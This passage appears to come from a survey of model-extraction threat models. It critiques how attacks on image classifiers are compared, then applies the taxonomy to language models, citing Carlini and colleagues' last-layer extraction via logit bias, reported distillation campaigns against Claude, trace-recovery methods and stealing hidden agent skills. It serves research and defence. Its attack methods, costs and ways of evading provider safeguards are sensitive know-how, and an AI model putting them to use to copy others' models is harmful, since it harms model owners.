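Faulty attack software can also produce a low score. The owner can test the software on a case with a published result, such as the CIFAR-10 classifier that Oliynyk and colleagues copied with 79% fidelity using 1,000 queries. If the software scores only 30% on that classifier, its low score on the owner's model is not evidence that the model resists extraction. If it reproduces the published result and none of the other checks raises the score, the owner has good evidence that the model resists these attacks at these budgets. A stronger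 pre-trained network could change the result, so the owner should repeat the test when one becomes available.

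## Comparing results and checking a stated threat model

An owner can fairly compare a test result with published ones only if the adversaries started with the same knowledge, because a high score may come from what the adversary had rather than from a good attack. Atli and colleagues ran KnockoffNets on the same image classifiers with two different collections of images. Copies made with ImageNet photographs were 71% to 95% accurate, while those made with retina scans were 4% to 42% accurate.

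An attack that produces a less accurate copy can be more worrying if it needs less information from the model. Atli and colleagues' copies of a traffic-sign classifier were 92.4% accurate when the attack used full probabilities and 91.6% accurate when it used labels alone. The owner could block the first attack by withholding the probabilities, but the second would still produce an almost equally accurate copy.

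Attacks that assume different knowledge can still be compared in one direction. Suppose two attacks have the same target, images and query budget, but one uses only labels and the other uses probabilities. If the label-only attack scores higher, it is the better attack, since the other adversary could have ignored the probabilities and run it too. If it scores lower, the results don't show whether the method or the extra information made the difference. Oliynyk and colleagues, who reviewed 47 papers, are stricter and consider a comparison meaningful only between attacks that assume the same knowledge.

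Even two tables in the same paper may not be comparable. Atli and colleagues report that copies made from the full probabilities of their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.2% accuracy in their main test and 71.1% in their test of reduced outputs, but they do not say what changed. In the second test, a copy made from labels alone reached 53.6%. Comparing it with the 88.2% figure would suggest that withholding probabilities lowers the copy's accuracy by 34.6 points, while the matched comparison with 71.1% gives 17.5.

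Researchers also tend to change several things at once. Shafran and colleagues describe an adversary by the images it has from the target's distribution, the images it has from elsewhere, and its policy for choosing queries. Published attacks differ in all three, so a higher score can't be attributed to any one of them. Surveys have the same problem. Wang and Luan list the accuracies of targets and copies from many papers and observe that recent methods come close to their targets, while earlier ones often fall well short, particularly when the copy has a different architecture. Readers can't tell from the list whether the recent methods are better or had an easier task.

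One remedy is to rerun the attacks under the same conditions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, did this for six attacks on language models. They fixed the target, the query budget and the test questions, but let each attack choose queries and train the copy in its own way. The ranking of the six attacks still changed depending on how success was measured.

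### How many published attacks are comparable

Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour and analysed the 47 on attacks against image classifiers, the largest group. Few of the 47 define a threat model explicitly, and some do not follow the one they define.

The researchers sorted the attacks by what the adversary knows:

- **Architecture:** the copy has the target's architecture or a different one.
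- **Data:** original, problem-domain, non-problem-domain or data-free.
- **Outputs:** labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients.

The grid has 24 settings (2 × 4 × 3). It excludes the query budget and the goal because researchers can make attacks comparable on those by reporting more numbers, such as both accuracy and fidelity, but changing what the adversary knows may require a different attack. For example, using real images in a data-free attack would defeat its purpose.

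The setting with the most papers is the one where the attacker uses a different architecture from the target model, has images from outside the problem domain, and receives only labels. It has at most 11 papers, and the architecture is unclear in two of them. A quarter of the settings have no papers, and more than half have three or fewer. At least five of the six empty settings involve explanations, so a model owner whose service returns explanations will often find no published result to compare with.

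The papers tend to assume adversaries who know little. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a successful attack by such an adversary is the greater threat, because it also works against services that disclose little. They would also like more attacks by well-informed adversaries, to test defences.

Two attacks in the same setting may still be hard to compare. The 47 papers use more than 20 datasets to train their targets, although 38 papers include CIFAR-10. No measure of success appears in all 47. Some papers report transferability, which is the share of adversarial examples made with the copy that also fool the target. This measure is relevant to an adversary doing reconnaissance. In the 12 papers whose methods Oliynyk and colleagues compared, the largest permitted change to an image ranges from 0.01 to 0.90. Larger changes fool a model more easily, so a high transferability score may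 reflect the size of the change more than the quality of the copy.

Inconsistent names for fidelity add to the confusion. In their earlier survey, Oliynyk and colleagues found it called "agreement", "similarity", "label prediction match", "approximation accuracy" and "extraction accuracy". The last is easy to mistake for accuracy. Wang and Luan use it when comparing defences, so readers have to check which of the two measures they mean.

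Copies with similar fidelity can also differ in how fairly they treat groups of people. In the census experiments of *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, measures of fairness between Black and white people varied among the slightly altered versions of the copy. An owner who fears that a rival will deploy a copy therefore can't use fidelity alone to judge how the copy will behave.

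### What each scheme records

The grid and the PINCH triples record different things.

| Item | PINCH triple | 24 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Detail of the outputs | Not recorded | Three levels |
| Architecture | Not recorded separately | Same as the copy's or different |
| Adversary's data | Two levels | Four levels |
| Hardware and software | Partly known or unknown | Not recorded |
| Side channels | Included under M_o | Excluded |
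| Pre-training | Not recorded | Not recorded |

In all 24 settings, the adversary has hidden access to the model and does not need to know the machine. If original data count as D_p and the other three classes as D_n, six settings fall under (M_h, S_n, D_p) and 18 under (M_h, S_n, D_n). Two tests can therefore share a triple but differ in outputs and architecture, which the grid was meant to distinguish.

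The grid covers only attacks that copy a model's behaviour through queries, so it excludes DeepSniffer and DeepRecon. The owner of a smart camera therefore needs the PINCH scheme, while the owner of an API will learn more from the grid.

The grid's architecture column records whether the target and the copy have the same architecture, which doesn't always reflect what the adversary knows. An adversary with no information may pick the same common network by chance, and one who knows the architecture may prefer a larger network. A report should give both the adversary's knowledge and the copy's architecture.

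### What to report

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that, before the experiments, researchers state what data the adversary has, what it knows about the architecture, which pre-trained models it uses and what they were trained on, what outputs it receives, and how many queries it can make. They also recommend attacking both a target from earlier papers and harder ones. If the original target is unavailable, researchers can train their own until it performs about as well.

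Researchers should compare a new attack with earlier ones from the same setting, and report accuracy and fidelity together with the target's accuracy. They should also relate the number of queries to the size of the target or its training set. For example, 50,000 queries is one per training image for CIFAR-10, but more than eight per training image for the bird classifier that Atli and colleagues attacked, which was trained on 5,994 images. An ablation study, which removes one component of the attack at a time, shows whether each component helps.

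Afterwards, researchers should test the attack on real services and against defences designed for the same threat model. They should also publish negative results and working code, and follow the usual practice for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Some of this advice is hard to follow. If no earlier attack exists for a setting, a researcher who wants a comparison has to adapt one from a similar setting and rerun it. Oliynyk and colleagues acknowledge other problems with testing on real services: the provider may change the model during the test, the researcher may be unable to measure the copy's accuracy on the original task, and copying the model may damage the owner's intellectual property. Such a test is therefore better used alongside a controlled experiment than in place of one.

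### Checking PINCH's KnockoffNets test

Hackett and colleagues label their KnockoffNets test (M_h, S_n, D_p). The table compares their stated threat model with the experiment they describe.

| Line | Stated threat model | Experiment | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | API calls only | Copies trained on the target's answers | Match |
| Output | Confidence values or labels | Not specified | Unclear |
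| Architecture | Known in some hidden-access attacks | Copy has the target's architecture | Known exactly |
| Environment | No knowledge needed | Attack uses nothing about the machine | Match |
| Data | Part of the target's dataset | Images apparently from the target's own dataset | Depends on the dataset |
| Copy's first weights | Untrained | Same training set-up as the targets, some of them pre-trained | Unclear |
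| Queries | No rate limit | 10,000, 50,000 or 80,000 | Match |

The clearest finding concerns the target's architecture. Hackett and colleagues give the copy the same architecture and describe KnockoffNets as requiring exact knowledge of it, although the original attack does not require it.

The data take more work to check because Hackett and colleagues do not say outright that they queried each target with the dataset it was trained on. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet both to train targets and to query them. They also set the number of queries for each dataset by the size of its training set, which strongly suggests that they did.

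| Target's dataset | Queries | Images available for training | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 60,000 | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100% |
| ImageNet | 80,000 | About 1.2 million | About 7% |

In the last row, the 80,000 queries used the whole training split of the ImageNet subset that Hackett and colleagues prepared, but the target models were pretrained, presumably on the usual 1.2 million images. "Partial" therefore fits MNIST and probably ImageNet, while for CIFAR-100 the adversary appears to lack only the labels.

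Hackett and colleagues set aside 20,000 ImageNet images to measure fidelity, but do not say whether the downloaded target models had been trained on them. If the models had, the scores measure agreement on images the targets had already seen, and may not carry over to new ones.

The fidelity results indicate how some of the copies were initialized. If an ImageNet copy had started from the same downloaded weights as its target, it would have agreed with the target on every image before the first query. The best fidelity was 0.29, so the ImageNet copies almost certainly started untrained. This reasoning doesn't work for MNIST and CIFAR-100, because Hackett and colleagues retrained those targets from ImageNet weights.

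These findings don't change the three letters, but they do change how a reader should interpret them. A fuller label would be "M_h, exact architecture known, output unspecified; S_n, not needed; D_p, unlabelled training images: 10,000 for MNIST, all 50,000 for CIFAR-100, 80,000 for ImageNet." In the grid, PINCH's test belongs with original data and the same architecture. It could go under either labels or probabilities, because the output is unspecified. The original attack on the bird classifier used mostly unrelated photographs, so it belongs with non-problem-domain data. PINCH's low scores are therefore weak evidence of how the original attack would perform.

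The label has a good defence. Hackett and colleagues allow for a known architecture in their definition of hidden access, and they disclose the copy's architecture when they describe the attack. A dataset includes its labels, so an adversary with all the images but no labels has only part of it. A well-informed adversary is also a reasonable choice for testing which architectures resist extraction. The experiment follows the threat model as they define it. The fault is mostly in the scheme, which has no letter for the architecture, so a reader who sees only the triple will underestimate this adversary.

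### Common faults and their signs

Most of this check needed only the description of the method and a few dataset sizes. The same approach works on other papers.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| The attack uses an architecture the adversary should not know | The target and the copy are always the same network |
| "Partial" data cover the whole training set | The number of queries equals the size of the training set |
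| "Unrelated" images show the target's classes | The two datasets share class names |
| A "data-free" attack depends on real images | The generator or the copy starts from pre-trained weights |
| The budget omits some queries | It equals the number of images used to train the copy, although the attack also queries for validation |
| The scoring images helped to choose the copy | The paper reports the best score during training and mentions no validation set |
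| The target is too inaccurate for a fair test | The paper gives no accuracy for the target |
| Earlier attacks faced a different target | Their scores come straight from other papers |
| An S_n attack relies on knowledge of the machine | Practice and test recordings come from the same device |
| The measurements do not come from the stated channel | The threat model names a probe, but the experiment uses a profiler |

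A sign is only a reason to read further. For example, Atli and colleagues openly report that 42% of the categories in their 256-category object dataset also appear in ImageNet, the source of their queries. Their copies of the object classifier and the traffic-sign classifier both kept 97% of their targets' accuracy, even though none of the traffic-sign classes appear in ImageNet. The overlap may have helped with the object classifier, but the attack can evidently succeed without it.

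Several signs can have an innocent explanation. A researcher may deliberately use the target's architecture to test the worst case, and a profiler may be an acceptable substitute for a probe if it records the same quantities. The paper should then state the reason in its threat model.

### A reporting template

A complete report combines the PINCH triple with the grid's output and architecture columns, and adds information that neither records. Jagielski and colleagues suggest two such items. The first is whether the adversary knows the model's inputs and classes. An image classifier obviously takes images, but a bank's customers may not know which facts about them its loan model uses. The second is whether a related model is publicly available, such as a smaller version trained to imitate the target or the pre-trained model the target started from.

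The template below describes one attack on the hospital's pneumonia classifier. The figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Theft: at least 90% of the target's accuracy |
| Target | ResNet-34, pre-trained on ImageNet, then trained on 20,000 X-rays; 92% accurate |
| Triple | (M_h, S_n, D_p) |
| Output | Label only; the attack does not use reply times |
| Knowledge of the target | Inputs and both classes known; architecture unknown; no public version |
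| Environment | Not needed |
| Images sent | 1,000 unlabelled X-rays from the same hospital, none used in training; random order |
| Other data | ImageNet, through the copy's pre-trained weights |
| Query budget | 1,000 through one account: 800 for training the copy, 200 for validation |
| Copy | DenseNet121; final version chosen by agreement on the 200 validation images |
| Scoring images | 2,000 later X-rays of other patients |
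| Result | Fidelity 88%, accuracy 85%; averages of five runs, standard deviation 2 points for each |
| Reference score | A copy that always answers "healthy": fidelity 70% |
| Not tested | Probabilities, larger budgets, other architectures for the copy |

The copy reached 85/92, or about 92%, of the target's accuracy, so the attack met its goal. Another team could test the effect of probabilities by changing only the output line. For a side-channel attack, the environment line would expand into knowledge, access and preparation, and the budget would include the number of recordings. If the attack recovered only an architecture, the result line would give how closely the recovered layers matched the true ones, with the formula used to measure the match.

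## Applying the taxonomy to language models and agents

The hospital can describe its test in one table because its classifier has two possible answers, one training set and one purpose. A language model behind an API writes text of any length, was trained on a large part of the public web, and serves customers who want anything from a translation to a working program. Someone who copies it usually wants particular abilities, such as programming, and trains another model on its answers. Laboratories call this distillation, a term also used for the legitimate practice of making smaller versions of one's own models.

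### What the API returns

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Customers normally see only the resulting text, but some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Many recent models also write out their working before they answer, and the provider can return this reasoning trace in full, summarise it or hide it. PINCH labels all these customers M_h, just as it does the customers of classifiers that return different amounts of detail.

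| Returned with the text | What it adds for the adversary |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Questions and answers to train a copy on |
| A summary of the reasoning | An outline of the steps behind each answer |
| The full reasoning trace | Worked examples of how to reach the answer |
| Token probabilities | Numerical information about the model's last layer |

Text alone, text with a summary of the trace, and text with the full trace can be ranked from weakest to strongest access, because an adversary with the full trace could write the summary. Token probabilities do not fit in this ranking because they help an adversary calculate parameters, while traces help one reproduce an ability. An adversary with token probabilities therefore cannot be ranked above or below one with traces.

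Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stopped returning readable reasoning, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably hid its Gemini models' reasoning traces because it feared copying.

Reasoning summaries still reveal a good deal. Zhang (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a model to write a plausible reasoning trace from a question, its answer and, where available, the summary. Copies trained on these traces did better in mathematics, science and programming than copies trained on answers and summaries.

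Anthropic has compared the effects of training a copy of Claude on full traces and on summaries. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a copy trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Withholding the full traces therefore lowered the copy's score by 8.6 points. Measuring how much the summaries improved the copy would also require its score before training.

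### Recovering the last layer from output scores

Token probabilities led to the clearest demonstration that hidden access can expose parameters of a commercial language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the way such a model calculates its final scores. For a prompt *p*, the earlier layers produce a list of *h* numbers, *g*(*p*), where *h* is called the hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights *W* to give one score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

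$$z = W\,g(p)$$

The vocabulary size *l* is much larger than the hidden dimension *h*. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open-weight model, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 4,096. The model computes each list of 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers, so the lists lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions.

A model's output scores can reveal its hidden dimension. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Two prompts produce the scores (2, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 5), and a third produces (4, 1, 5), which is three times the first list minus twice the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, so the adversary can conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

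For a real model, the adversary collects more lists than the hidden dimension and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors make every list appear to add a little new information, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the amount added drops sharply. On six open models, the count almost exactly matched the published dimension, except for GPT-2 Small, where the count was 757 instead of 768 because the model turned out to use only 757 of its dimensions.

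An attacker can also recover *W* from the same lists, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*. Multiplying *W* by *G* and applying the inverse of *G* to *g*(*p*) leaves every score unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell from the outputs which version the owner has. The doubled and halved weights of a ReLU network are a simpler case of this ambiguity.

Commercial APIs returned only partial lists of log-probabilities. OpenAI's returned those of the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By raising the scores of other tokens, Carlini and colleagues could move them into the top five and reconstruct the rest of the list. They attacked five models with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed the dimensions they found.

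| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

Finding ada's hidden dimension took up to two million queries and cost about a dollar. Image services charged Orekondy and colleagues far more per query, so a query budget that looks impractical against a classifier may be trivial against a language model. A threat model should therefore state the price per query as well as the query budget.

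The attack recovers only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to others. In the LLaMA model, that layer has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. Knowing the hidden dimension alone is still useful, because it tends to increase with a model's size, which many providers keep secret.

In PINCH's terms the adversary is (M_h, S_n, D_n), which means they have no leak, no knowledge of the machine and only random prompts. No other triple grants less, yet this adversary still recovered weights that OpenAI had not published. M_h describes only how information reaches the adversary, so it doesn't limit what they can work out from it.

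OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues say only that the changes are similar to their own suggestions, which include removing the control over scores, adding noise, and refusing requests that combine the control with probabilities. Refusing those requests would make the attack about ten times as expensive but would not stop it. With the control alone, their best method needed 3.7 queries for each score, compared with 0.25 when the API also returned probabilities. The output line of a language model's threat model should therefore also list the settings a customer can change.

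### Why the data labels blur

PINCH classifies adversaries partly by whether they hold some of the target's dataset. Much of a general-purpose model's training text comes from the public web, so anyone who has downloaded Wikipedia very probably holds some of it and counts as D_p. But developers seldom publish a list of their training data, so the same person doesn't know what else the developer used and could as easily count as D_n. The choice of label hardly matters, because a copy of Wikipedia does little to help someone reproduce another model's skill at repairing software.

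After pretraining on web text, developers also train language models on examples of good answers and on tasks that give rewards. This later training data is much harder to find in public, so an adversary who holds some of it has an advantage. D_p would be more informative for language models if it referred to this data.

The adversary's own model matters more than either kind of text. Pre-trained weights already bring hidden data into attacks on image classifiers, and an adversary who starts from an open-weight language model has a copy that can write, translate and program before the first query. Scoring the finished copy against the target then credits the attack with abilities it did not supply. A better measure is the share of the gap that the attack closed:

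$$\text{Share recovered} = \frac{\text{copy} - \text{start}}{\text{target} - \text{start}}$$

Suppose the starting model scores 60% on a programming test, the target 80% and the copy 76%. The copy has 95% of the target's score, but the starting model already had 75% of it. The attack closed 80% of the gap between the starting model and the target, or 16 of 20 points.

An owner who builds on an open-weight model is more exposed than one who trains from scratch, because the adversary may start from the same weights. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack that assumed a public pre-trained model with a private final layer and extracted that layer. The data entry for a language model should therefore include the starting model, its score and the source of the prompts.

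### What outsiders know about the serving system

Providers publish little about the machines that run their models. GPT-4's technical report omits the hardware, the architecture and the model's size. An adversary who trains a copy on a model's answers doesn't need these details, so most copying through an API falls under S_n (not needed).

Leaks matter to an adversary who can get closer to the hardware. Carlini and colleagues exclude timing and other side channels from their own threat model, but cite work from 2020 in which an adversary on the same server recovered the sizes of all the hidden layers. Energon (2025) and Horvath and colleagues (2026) also describe GPU leaks, but both studies needed measurements that an API customer can't take, and neither copied a model behind a commercial API. These findings give a company that runs its model on shared or accessible machines good reason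 to test (M_o, S_p, D_n), but they are much weaker evidence about attacks by remote customers.

An attacker may not even know which model is answering. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, secretly sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models over ten days and returned Claude's answers. If so, anyone trying to copy Kimi through that service could have been copying Claude. A tester who reaches a model through a reseller or a routing service should check the model's identity before attributing results to it.

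### Copying reported by the laboratories

American laboratories have described copying on a far larger scale than in any academic experiment. OpenAI raised the matter in early 2025, and in February 2026 it sent a memo about it to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In the memo, quoted by The News, OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to employees of DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, had used third-party routers to disguise their origin. It added that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. Google reported the same month that it had identified a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it detected the campaign in real time and protected Gemini's reasoning traces.

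Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). By September the company was accusing seven such laboratories and gave counts for five.

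| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover periods too different in length to compare directly. Alibaba's total is more than twelve times DeepSeek's, but if Alibaba's campaign lasted all three months, its daily average was only about twice as high.

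Per-account query limits would have done little against the campaigns Anthropic described in February, which averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates copying through queries as low to moderate in difficulty where a provider lacks safeguards such as access controls and query limits. Claude had safeguards, and much of the effort Anthropic describes went into evading them with false identities, stolen payment cards and resellers. Grosse and colleagues recommended that researchers study attacks with fewer than 100 queries, which may suit a small company's classifier but not a provider facing adversaries like these.

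Some of the copying requires no queries from the copier. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, whose sources had recorded other people's sessions. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks.

### What is disputed

Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Outsiders can't examine most of this evidence. A US government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), makes similar accusations, names six companies and puts the total at billions of tokens. It says that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two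 models on the list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain the list, but not the dates.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. China's government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale.

People also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) presents the case as a question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects here to the lack of permission, the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms and regional restrictions. It also warns that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

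The hardest question is how much the copying contributed. The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but a count of exchanges doesn't measure what a company's models learned from them. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered, so the collected data could have helped a great deal. Measuring how much it did help would require training the same model with and without the data, which only the accused companies can do.

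It is also uncertain whether providers can stop distillation. The Taipei Times (2026) interprets OpenAI's memo as a sign that blocking had not ended the problem. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new measures had reduced the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. One of these measures stops new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. The figure can cover only copying that Anthropic recognises. The measures also cost Anthropic revenue, as 许 reports that it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

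Most of these cases fit (M_h, S_n, D_n), with text and sometimes reasoning traces as the output. The conversations SenseTime bought fit M_h with a query budget of zero, as does the bystander who films a robot. The triple is correct, but a provider learns very little from it because it also covers the researchers who spent $4 extracting ada's last layer. The goal, the number of accounts, the starting model and the source of the prompts distinguish the cases. For instance, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot are said to have used their own customers' conversations as prompts, which gave them realistic questions that a new competitor would struggle to collect.

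### Agents with hidden skills

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a program, to carry out a task. Vendors can specialise an agent with a skill, which is a package of instructions, reference data and helper programs. They can then sell the agent's results while keeping the skill secret. *Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary who is a paying customer of such a service. The adversary knows the skill's name and short description, can submit a limited number of tasks, and wants a skill that works as well as the original. The vendor blocks requests to reveal the skill's files.

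Tsai and colleagues define three levels of observation, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What the adversary sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The final message and any returned files | A medical coding service that returns only finished work |
| Trace | Also the agent's tool calls, with their inputs and results | An agent that shows its steps so that customers can check them |
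| Differential | Also the underlying model, instructions and tools, and what the same agent does without the skill | An open-weight model in published software, with the skill kept on a protected server |

In their example, a customer sends a security alert to an agent that decides whether the alert needs attention. With Output access, the customer learns that the agent escalated three network connections. Trace access also shows the measurements the agent took, which hint at its thresholds. With Differential access, the customer also sends the alert to an agent without the skill. That agent escalates nothing, so the customer can conclude that the escalation rule comes from the skill.

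No level guarantees recovery of the exact files. Two skills may differ only in a passage that the agent never uses, so no task would reveal the difference. Tsai and colleagues therefore score a stolen skill by how well it performs on new tasks.

Their attack recovered 86.8% of the original skill's performance with Output access, 87.0% with Trace and 86.0% with Differential, using a median of 32 tasks per skill. The 86.8% figure is the best case, since the paper's introduction gives a range of 35.8% to 86.8% across the models that ran the hidden skill. The number of these models is also inconsistent, at three in the introduction and four in the abstract.

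This attack scored nearly the same across the levels, so it gained almost nothing from the extra observations. The levels are still worth distinguishing because an earlier attack, SigLeak, can't run without those observations. Hiding the tool calls rules out SigLeak, but a vendor would be unwise to rely on hiding them.

PINCH would label all three adversaries M_h, because they see only what the service returns. The levels describe them much better than the two-way split, but the highest level combines seeing the tool calls, which depends on what the vendor returns, with running the agent without its skill, which depends on what the adversary knows about the software. PINCH classifies that knowledge under environment. Treating the two advantages separately leaves one combination without a level.

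| | Sees only the final result | Also sees the tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot run the agent without the skill | Output | Trace |
| Can run it without the skill | No level | Differential |

The missing case is realistic because a vendor could build an agent on an open-weight model and published software, add a skill, and return only the finished work. The customer could still run the same agent without the skill and compare the two results.

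A single scale has the same problem for language models, because reasoning traces and token probabilities help an adversary in different ways. A threat model for either kind of system should keep M_h, list what the service returns and the settings a customer can change, and put knowledge of the surrounding software under environment. For the vendor in the missing case, the entry might read: "M_h, final result only, 32 tasks; S_p, underlying model, instructions and tools known, agent can be run without the skill; D_n, tasks written by the adversary."
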